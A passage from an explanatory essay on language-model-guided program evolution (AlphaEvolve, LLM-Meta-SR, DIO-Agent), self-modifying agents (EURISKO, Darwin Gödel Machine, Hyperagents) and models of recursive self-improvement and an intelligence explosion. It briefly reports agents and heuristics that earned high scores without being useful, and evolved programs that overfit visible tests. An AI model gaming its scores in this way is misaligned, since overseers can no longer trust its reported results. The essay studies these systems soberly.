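Average performance did matter in Google's engineering problems, and the tests there were more thorough. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines had to beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google introduced the rule everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another change gave a 32% speedup to an already optimised piece of code that language models depend on. A simplification of a chip circuit was less impressive, since the tools Google uses later in the design process found it independently.

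AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the models it uses. Training Gemini involves multiplying large matrices in smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and on details of the chip. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve half the shapes that engineers used and kept the other half for testing. The evolved rule for choosing tile sizes made this code 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. The change shortens the next model's training but does not by itself make that model better at proposing programs.

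### What the ablations show

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on the matrix problem and the sphere problem, removing one part of the system at a time to see how much worse the rest performed. They ran each version three times. In the version without evolution, the model received the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes. This version did clearly worse with the same computation, so the evolutionary loop improves results beyond what repeated requests to the model achieve. Leaving out the background information in the prompt also worsened results on both problems. On the matrix problem, results also fell when they used only a small model, let only one function evolve, or stopped the instructions from evolving.

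None of the AlphaEvolve ablations replaced the language model with random mutation, so they do not measure how many tests the model saves. The closest comparison is with FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that used small language models to evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines. FunSearch needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. Since both use language models, this difference shows the combined benefit of better models, fuller prompts and a more flexible design.

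The smaller number of proposals also did not cut the search's total computing a thousandfold. FunSearch needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. Each AlphaEvolve test can use about 100 hours of computing, so 1,000 tests at that rate take 100,000 hours. Part of the computing saved by testing fewer proposals therefore goes into harder problems, as Koza expected would happen with faster computers.

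### Cheaper successors

Other groups soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats its published results on five of nine problems. It also beats two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine with the same budget. Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, had reported a record for packing circles after only about 150 proposals. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to construct tables of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern.

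One of the simplest successors, *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (September 2026), reports ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, at a total cost of $28. The system is a single Python script that calls a language model once per iteration. It keeps one champion program instead of a population, which makes it a hill climber of the kind that Lang tested on Koza's early problems, as did Juels and Wattenberg. It seems that good proposals from a language model can make up for a very simple search, at least where a computer can measure progress precisely.

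Even when a language model reduces the number of proposals needed, the search still has to be run repeatedly. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that hard problems may still take thousands of evaluations, and that results vary so much between runs that checking an apparent improvement is expensive. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search strategies on five common problems, using many combinations of the number of starting seeds and the number of iterations. On one problem, the strategy that looked worst with one seed was the best with forty. On another, the best number of iterations was well below the usual number, and the budget would have been better spent on more seeds. Papers in this field usually report a single combination, often with one seed, so many of their rankings may not hold for a different budget.

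### A language model designs a selection operator

*LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to evolve genetic programming's selection operator, which chooses the parents of each new generation. The genetic programming system's task was symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data.

The meta level evolves a population of 20 operators, each a short Python function, over 20 generations. In every generation GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, writes 19 operators by combining pairs of parents and one by altering the best operator so far, which gives about 400 candidates in total. A quick check on made-up data removes those that crash or are extremely slow. Each remaining operator then guides genetic programming runs on four datasets, with 100 formulas and 30 generations per run. The operator's score is the average accuracy of the resulting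 formulas on data that the runs did not use.

One such search takes up to 1,600 runs of 3,000 fitness evaluations, or 4.8 million evaluations. Testing an operator takes hundreds of seconds, much longer than the language model takes to write it. At 300 seconds each, 400 tests run one after another would take about 33 hours.

The system pairs parents that do well on different datasets. It picks the first parent at random. For each possible partner, it takes the better of the two parents' scores on each dataset and averages them, then chooses the partner with the highest average. Suppose operator A is picked first and scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two datasets, while B scores 0.8 and 0.6, and C scores 0.4 and 0.9. B has a higher average than C on its own, but A and B together average only 0.75, while A and C average 0.9, so the system pairs A with C.

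The model can blend the parents as well as recombine their parts. For example, one parent evaluated formulas on subsets of at least 7 data points and the other on subsets of at least 10, and the model set their child's minimum to 8. Subtree crossover could have copied either number but would not have produced one in between.

Zhang and colleagues tested the best operator, which they call Omni, on 116 datasets that had played no part in the search. These runs lasted 100 generations instead of 30, so they also showed whether the advantage survived in longer runs. The rivals were nine selection methods designed by people, one of them in two versions. With 30 runs on each dataset, the results against four of them were:

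| Rival | Omni better | No clear difference | Omni worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALex, a fast variant of lexicase selection | 43 | 60 | 13 |
| Lexicase selection with an automatic tolerance | 66 | 41 | 9 |
| Tournaments of three | 71 | 36 | 9 |
| Tournaments of seven | 73 | 35 | 8 |

A corrected version of Omni also improved one of the strongest existing symbolic regression systems, which then ranked first in accuracy among 28 methods.

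Most of Omni's wins over DALex in the table came from one family of artificial datasets, named after the statistician Jerome Friedman. This family makes up 60 of the 116 test datasets and two of the four training datasets. It accounts for at least 30 of Omni's 43 wins, while most of Omni's losses came from outside it. On the other 56 test datasets, Omni had no clear advantage. The result is good evidence that the search can find an excellent operator for problems like those it trained on, but weaker evidence that it can do so for other problems.

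People also supplied much of the design. The prompt listed the properties of a good selection operator, and a code template outlined a way to get them, which was to choose half of the parents for their performance on different subsets of the data, then give each a partner that makes different errors, perhaps with a penalty for complexity. Omni follows this outline and fills in the details. Without this help, the best training score fell from 0.86 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the evolved operator beat tournament selection but not lexicase selection. With the newer GPT-5 mini, the score fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

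Omni also had a bug that didn't appear in training because all four training datasets were large enough to avoid it. Omni divides part of the data into 25 consecutive blocks of at least seven points each. If that part has only 100 points, the last ten blocks are empty, and for those blocks Omni picks the smallest formula, however inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues found the bug by reading the code and fixed it by replacing the empty blocks with random samples.

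A language model can shorten the search for a better procedure, but it cannot reduce the number of runs needed to show that the procedure is better. Confirming the result for Omni took far more computation than finding the operator. The comparison with competing methods used 30 runs per method on each of 116 datasets. That came to 38,280 runs and about 383 million fitness evaluations, roughly 80 times as many evaluations as one search.

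### Comparing the counts with blind search

Neither AlphaEvolve's developers nor Zhang and colleagues ran blind search on the same problem for comparison. The available counts come from different problems and show only the rough scale:

| Search | Source of new programs | Programs tested | One test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koza's low-pass filter | Crossover and mutation | 21 million | One circuit simulation |
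| Lones's optimisers | Random variation of Push code | About 10,000 per search | Ten trials of 1,000 evaluations |
| FunSearch | Small language models | Millions | Up to 20 minutes on one processor |
| AlphaEvolve | Larger language models | Thousands | Seconds to about 100 hours of computing |
| LLM-Meta-SR | A small language model | About 400 | Four genetic programming runs |

Lones's work and LLM-Meta-SR are the most comparable, because both evolve part of a search method. LLM-Meta-SR tested about a twenty-fifth as many programs as Lones did. But Lones started from random code, while LLM-Meta-SR gave its language model an outline of the answer, so some of the difference is due to human input. FunSearch's count also shows that using a language model does not guarantee a small number of tests.

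### A problem the model cannot look up

A language model may do well because it recognises the problem and recalls a known solution. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) made such recall harder in *Agentic Reverse Engineering* by hiding what each program was for. The model sees only examples of inputs and outputs, such as 4 → [2, 2] and 12 → [2, 2, 3], and has to work out that the program lists prime factors. A task counts as solved only if the model's program is also right on hidden examples.

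Their system, DIO-Agent, uses a language model as the mutation operator in an evolutionary search. It introduces the examples from easy to hard, shows the model which answers were wrong, and asks it to try simple changes before adding conditions or loops. Dong and colleagues compared it with other methods, including an older one that searches for a program without a language model. The methods that needed a model used DeepSeek V3.2:

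| Method | Basic tasks solved | Algorithms | Geometry | Tasks with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without a language model | 21% | 20% | 0% | 17% |
| One direct answer from the model | 35% | 49% | 33% | 11% |
| FunSearch | 47% | 66% | 39% | 29% |
| AlphaEvolve | 52% | 60% | 56% | 22% |
| DIO-Agent | 61% | 71% | 61% | 41% |

Language models helped even when they were given no description of the task, so their benefit doesn't come only from remembering named problems. The differences between the evolutionary systems are less certain. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 18 geometry tasks, in which case DIO-Agent solved one more task than AlphaEvolve. Dong and colleagues do not report how many programs the older method tried, so the methods can be compared on success but not on the number of tests.

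In one experiment that compared equal numbers of proposals from the same kind of model, DIO-Agent's 40 iterations solved 64% of the tasks, while the best of 40 independent attempts solved 40%. This agrees with AlphaEvolve's ablation, in which building on earlier programs also beat starting afresh. But more iterations do not always help. In a sample of 30 tasks, AlphaEvolve's programs passed about half of the hidden examples at both the first and last checkpoints, while the share passed by DIO-Agent's programs rose from 37% to 66%.

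Many failures came from how programs were scored. Of 42 DIO-Agent runs that failed on the hidden examples, 36 had ended with a perfect score on the visible ones. Their programs averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for successful runs, because they contained many special cases instead of the general rule. On a task about adding numbers in base 7, the final program was right on every visible example and wrong on every hidden one, though a programmer who knew the task could write the addition in a few lines. Once a wrong program has a perfect score, even a correct proposal from the model can't score higher, so the search has no basis for replacing it.

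### The need for a reliable score

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic score. Mathematics can provide an especially reliable one. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus combines language models and evolutionary search with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The Cuban broadcaster Perlavisión reported in *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas* that the system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Critics replied that several of the solutions answered reworded versions of the problems or were already in the literature, which Lean cannot check.

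Recalling a published search procedure is useful to someone who only wants a better one, and may save the whole search. Recall matters more for claims of invention, because a short search may mean that the answer was already in the training data. This objection doesn't apply to the new matrix methods and the 593 spheres, which beat every result known at the time.

Most problems have no equivalent of Lean, so people have to work out how to score a candidate. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Counts of evaluations do not include that time.

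## Whether improvements to a search procedure compound

A better search procedure can help find the next improvement to itself. If each improvement speeds up the next, a modest start could lead to very fast progress. Schmidhuber had this possibility in mind when he designed programs that rewrite the programs that rewrite other programs. Sceptics answer that a search finds the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last.

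### A model with two numbers

Let each round of improvement make the search g times as fast, and let the next improvement take h times as much searching to find. Each round then takes h/g times as long as the one before. If the first takes T years, all the rounds together take

T × (1 + h/g + (h/g)² + (h/g)³ + …)

years. When h is smaller than g, this endless sum has a finite total, T × g/(g − h). Otherwise it grows without limit.

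Suppose the first round takes one year and each improvement makes the search 1.25 times as fast (g = 1.25). If improvements stay equally hard to find (h = 1), the rounds last 1 year, 0.8 years, 0.64 years and so on, and an unlimited number of them fit into five years. If each improvement is 1.5 times as hard to find as the last (h = 1.5), each round takes 1.2 times as long as the one before.

| g | h | Tenth round | First ten rounds | All rounds |
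|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.13 years | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 year | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 5.2 years | 26 years | no limit |
| 1 | 1.5 | 38 years | 113 years | no limit |

In the last row, the improvements do not help the search that finds them, and ten improvements take 113 years, compared with 26 in the row above. Gains can therefore build on one another and be well worth having even while progress slows down. Rapid progress requires g to stay larger than h for many rounds.

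AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time corresponds to a g of about 1.01 for that part of the work. With a gain that small, all the rounds together would take 101 times as long as the first, even if later improvements were no harder to find.

### The part that does not get shorter

The five-year total assumes that every part of a round shrinks. A better procedure may need fewer tests, but each test still takes as long as before. Koza noted that simulators used the majority of the computer time for most of the results on his list. If a simulator takes 95% of a run, cutting the time spent breeding programs to zero makes the run only about 1.05 times as fast. Any larger saving has to come from running fewer simulations, and each run needs at least one.

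Now let a tenth of the first year be testing that no procedure can avoid. With g = 1.25 and h = 1, round n takes

0.9 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.1

years. The first ten rounds take 5.0 years instead of 4.5, which is hardly a difference. But no later round can take less than 0.1 years, so there can never be more than ten a year. Once the rounds are close to that length, speeding up the rest of the search is pointless and only a cheaper test would help. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

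Extra machines can run more tests at once, but they cannot shorten any one test. If judging a new procedure takes one 80-hour run, like those that matched the recent circuit patents, only about 109 successive rounds fit in a year, however many computers are available. The number of rounds in a fixed time is therefore limited, although 109 useful rounds in a year would still be extremely fast. Fewer rounds would fit if harder problems also needed longer tests.

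### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, was the first well-known program to modify its own methods. Lenat's previous program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. It reached ideas such as prime numbers but then found little more of interest. Lenat concluded that exploring new areas required new heuristics. He designed EURISKO to store its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that one heuristic could examine and change another.

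EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget. Lenat entered fleets that he and EURISKO designed together, and won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%. Each morning he had gone through its overnight results and steered it towards the promising ones.

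EURISKO did not keep getting better at improving itself, and people disagree about why. Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of the difficulty to representation. AM's mathematical concepts were short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics were longer, and small changes mostly turned them into nonsense. Changes became useful again only after Lenat designed a new language that split each heuristic into many small parts. He later decided that such programs also lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and spent the following decades writing it down in a project called Cyc.

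Another explanation is that the program was limited by code it could not change. Some heuristics, like some agents in the later Darwin Gödel Machine, earned high ratings without being useful, so Lenat prevented the heuristics from modifying a core of the code. On this view, the core was too weak for the program to keep improving, and the heuristics never became good enough to work without it. Schmidhuber makes much the same complaint, that such systems cannot change some of their essential parts.

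Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, expects self-improvement to be explosive under the right conditions. He thinks EURISKO did not meet those conditions because its changes to itself were either blind or followed simple rules, so too few of them led to further improvements.

In the model's terms, Lenat's explanation is that h was too large, Yudkowsky's is that g was too small, and the protected-core explanation is that g was exactly 1 for one essential part. All three may be right. Deciding between them would have required a series of scores and a comparison with a version whose heuristics stayed fixed. Lenat described individual discoveries instead, so nobody can say how many rounds of improvement EURISKO completed. Underneath, it had only Lisp and the protected core, with no trained model that could have changed.

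### The Darwin Gödel Machine against a fixed improver

That comparison came four decades later. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent. It consisted of a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Every iteration produces a new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
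2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of problems reported in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. In the version with a fixed improver, the original agent made every modification, so better agents had no influence on how later ones came about. The scores after 80 iterations were:

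| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive, always changing the latest agent | 23% | 14% |
| Fixed improver | 39% | 28% |
| Always changing the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

On the whole of Polyglot, the full system's best agent scored 30.7%, against 14.2% for the starting agent.

The fixed improver produced most of the gain without self-improvement, 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Letting agents modify themselves added the other 11 and 10 points. Luck is unlikely to explain all of that, since three Polyglot runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The agents also became more reliable at making modifications. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% under the fixed improver. In the model, that is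 evidence of a g above 1.

The full SWE-bench run gained more than the run with the fixed improver, but it took about two weeks and $22,000, while the fixed-improver run cost about $10,000. The fixed improver gained more per dollar. Spending another $12,000 on it might not have closed the gap, though, because its progress had levelled off early.

The system made two agents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, so in 80 iterations a single line of descent could contain at most about 40 changes on SWE-bench and 20 on Polyglot. The scores do not show the rounds getting shorter.

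The language model stayed frozen while the code around it evolved. Evolution added a tool that shows selected lines of a file, another that replaces a short passage instead of the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. Such changes help a model use the ability it already has, and their value varied greatly between models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the earlier Claude used in the SWE-bench run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19% and the evolved agent 59.5%. When they replaced OpenAI's o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Polyglot, the starting agent scored 35.6% and the evolved agent 36.8%. Switching models raised the starting agent's Polyglot score more than 80 iterations of self-modification had.

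### Taking a better improver to a new task

*Darwin Gödel Machine* has had several successors. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one called Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Most of these systems rely on an agent getting better at improving itself as it gets better at programming. *Hyperagents* points out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at improving itself.

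*Hyperagents* also makes the improver editable. One program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both. The only instruction the first meta agent receives is to modify any part of the code. Over 100 iterations, the system worked on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Median scores over five runs, on tests that the search had not used, were:

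| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Fixed improver | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to the tasks by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The last two rows do not differ by a statistically significant amount, so the system roughly matched an improver that people had adapted for the purpose. The zeros make the progress on paper review look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from correcting that.

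The next experiment tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to another subject. Zhang and her co-workers took evolved agents from these runs to a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped the meta agents from changing further. In 50 iterations, the evolved meta agents raised the score by 0.63, while the original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero. Moving only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.62 and moving only the task agent gave 0.10, so almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent.

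The evolved meta agents had begun to keep records. One wrote that its 55th generation judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that the 64th was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. Recording and comparing results in this way is useful for almost any task, which makes the transfer plausible.

However, this head start did not clearly compound in a longer experiment, where the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations. Runs that began with transferred agents reached 0.64 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. The 0.64 is also barely above the 0.63 that the transferred agents had reached in 50 iterations with their meta agents fixed. The task may have left little room for improvement, since a human-designed grader scored 0.67 on the same test. The system reached 0.70 when it started from that grader.

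The sequence has only two searches, one of 100 iterations followed by one of up to 200. The language models stayed frozen here too. The tests also stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. *Hyperagents* presents its results as a sign that gains may accumulate across runs, but says they do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Its token use also illustrates the limit that testing imposes. A run of 100 iterations used about 33 million tokens (pieces of text that a language model reads or writes) to modify agents and 50.6 million to test them. A meta agent that used no tokens would therefore reduce the total by only about 40%. These figures exclude the computing needed to train the simulated robots.

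### Yudkowsky's argument from protected levels

AI research is a much larger case of the same loop. AI systems write code and suggest experiments for the people who build their successors, and the underlying model does change from one generation to the next.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that nothing in the history of life is a good guide to what happens when a search procedure can improve itself. Natural selection produced very complex animals, but they hardly ever changed how natural selection works. Sexual recombination was a rare exception, and evolution went faster afterwards. People have likewise built science on earlier science while using the same brain as the first farmers. In both cases progress sped up although the design process stayed almost the same. An AI that could also redesign that process would use each gain to make further gains. Below some level of ability it would achieve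 nothing, and above that level its progress would be quite unlike anything earlier.

Yudkowsky also answers the objection that each step may need exponentially more work. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure to the ancestors of humans, and successive gains in intelligence do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. In the model, this is an argument that h is not far above 1.

The reply assumes a natural scale for intelligence on which those gains were equal steps, and nobody has such a scale. Evolution's steps may also have been easy ones that engineers have already taken. Yudkowsky calls the reasoning analogical and best suited to qualitative predictions. The experiments so far neither confirm nor refute it, because the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor did not modify their most important part, the language model.

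### Whether researchers can replace experiments

If AI systems become as good as human researchers, companies can run very many of them, but the computers available for experiments will not multiply at the same rate. Experiments would then limit AI research as simulators limited Koza's runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this limit is. They write the rate at which algorithms improve as

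dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power for research, and L is the combined research labour of people and AI systems. θ sets the overall pace. When φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, so L grows with A.

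F combines computing and labour, and its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. With both inputs equally important and computing power held fixed, research effort grows like this:

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the research effort. An explosion in the quality of algorithms then requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, φ + λ only has to exceed 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, for example, an explosion would occur if labour can replace computing, but not if it can't.

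To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. Their first estimate is 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.58% more computing per employee. This suggests that computing and employees are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second calculation accounts for the growth of the models by counting how many experiments close to the size of the best current model a company could afford. Such experiments need far more computing than they used to, so by this measure experiments became more expensive relative to salaries. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible under the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra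 progress.

The data cannot show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, from four companies, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is based on better data, but if its equation were right, adding model size should not have changed the result.

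This disagreement also depends on how much compute a trial needs. Researchers with more time to think can design better experiments, or run them on small models and extrapolate. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

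People can be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most that research could speed up with unlimited computing if AI can do only a share α of the tasks. For a fixed number of people, the maximum is

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times their unaided capacity. Here σ, which is below 1, measures how far progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of it on others. If AI does 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, research can become at most 100 times as productive. With a σ of 0.2 the maximum is about 18. A bottleneck can therefore rule out an unlimited explosion and still leave room for an enormous acceleration.

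*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that better AI could speed up research less if there is a shortage of computing to train new models, computing to run AI systems as researchers, or data.

### Faster and slower forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay of 13 November 2026, he said he had changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Patel now thinks AI will equal the best human AI researchers in a couple of years at most, and possibly in only months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his broader forecast that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human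 experts in every field.

AI's results in mathematics are strong evidence that it can do difficult intellectual work, but weaker evidence about how quickly AI can improve itself. A computer can check a finished proof without building anything, but testing a new way of training a large model may require a large training run. If labour can replace such runs, AI research could progress as mathematics has. Otherwise, AI could match the best researchers and still have to wait for training runs to finish.

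The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 study of the returns to research that Erdil co-wrote found, on imperfect and mixed evidence, that φ + λ might exceed 1. That would be enough for an explosion if labour can replace computing.
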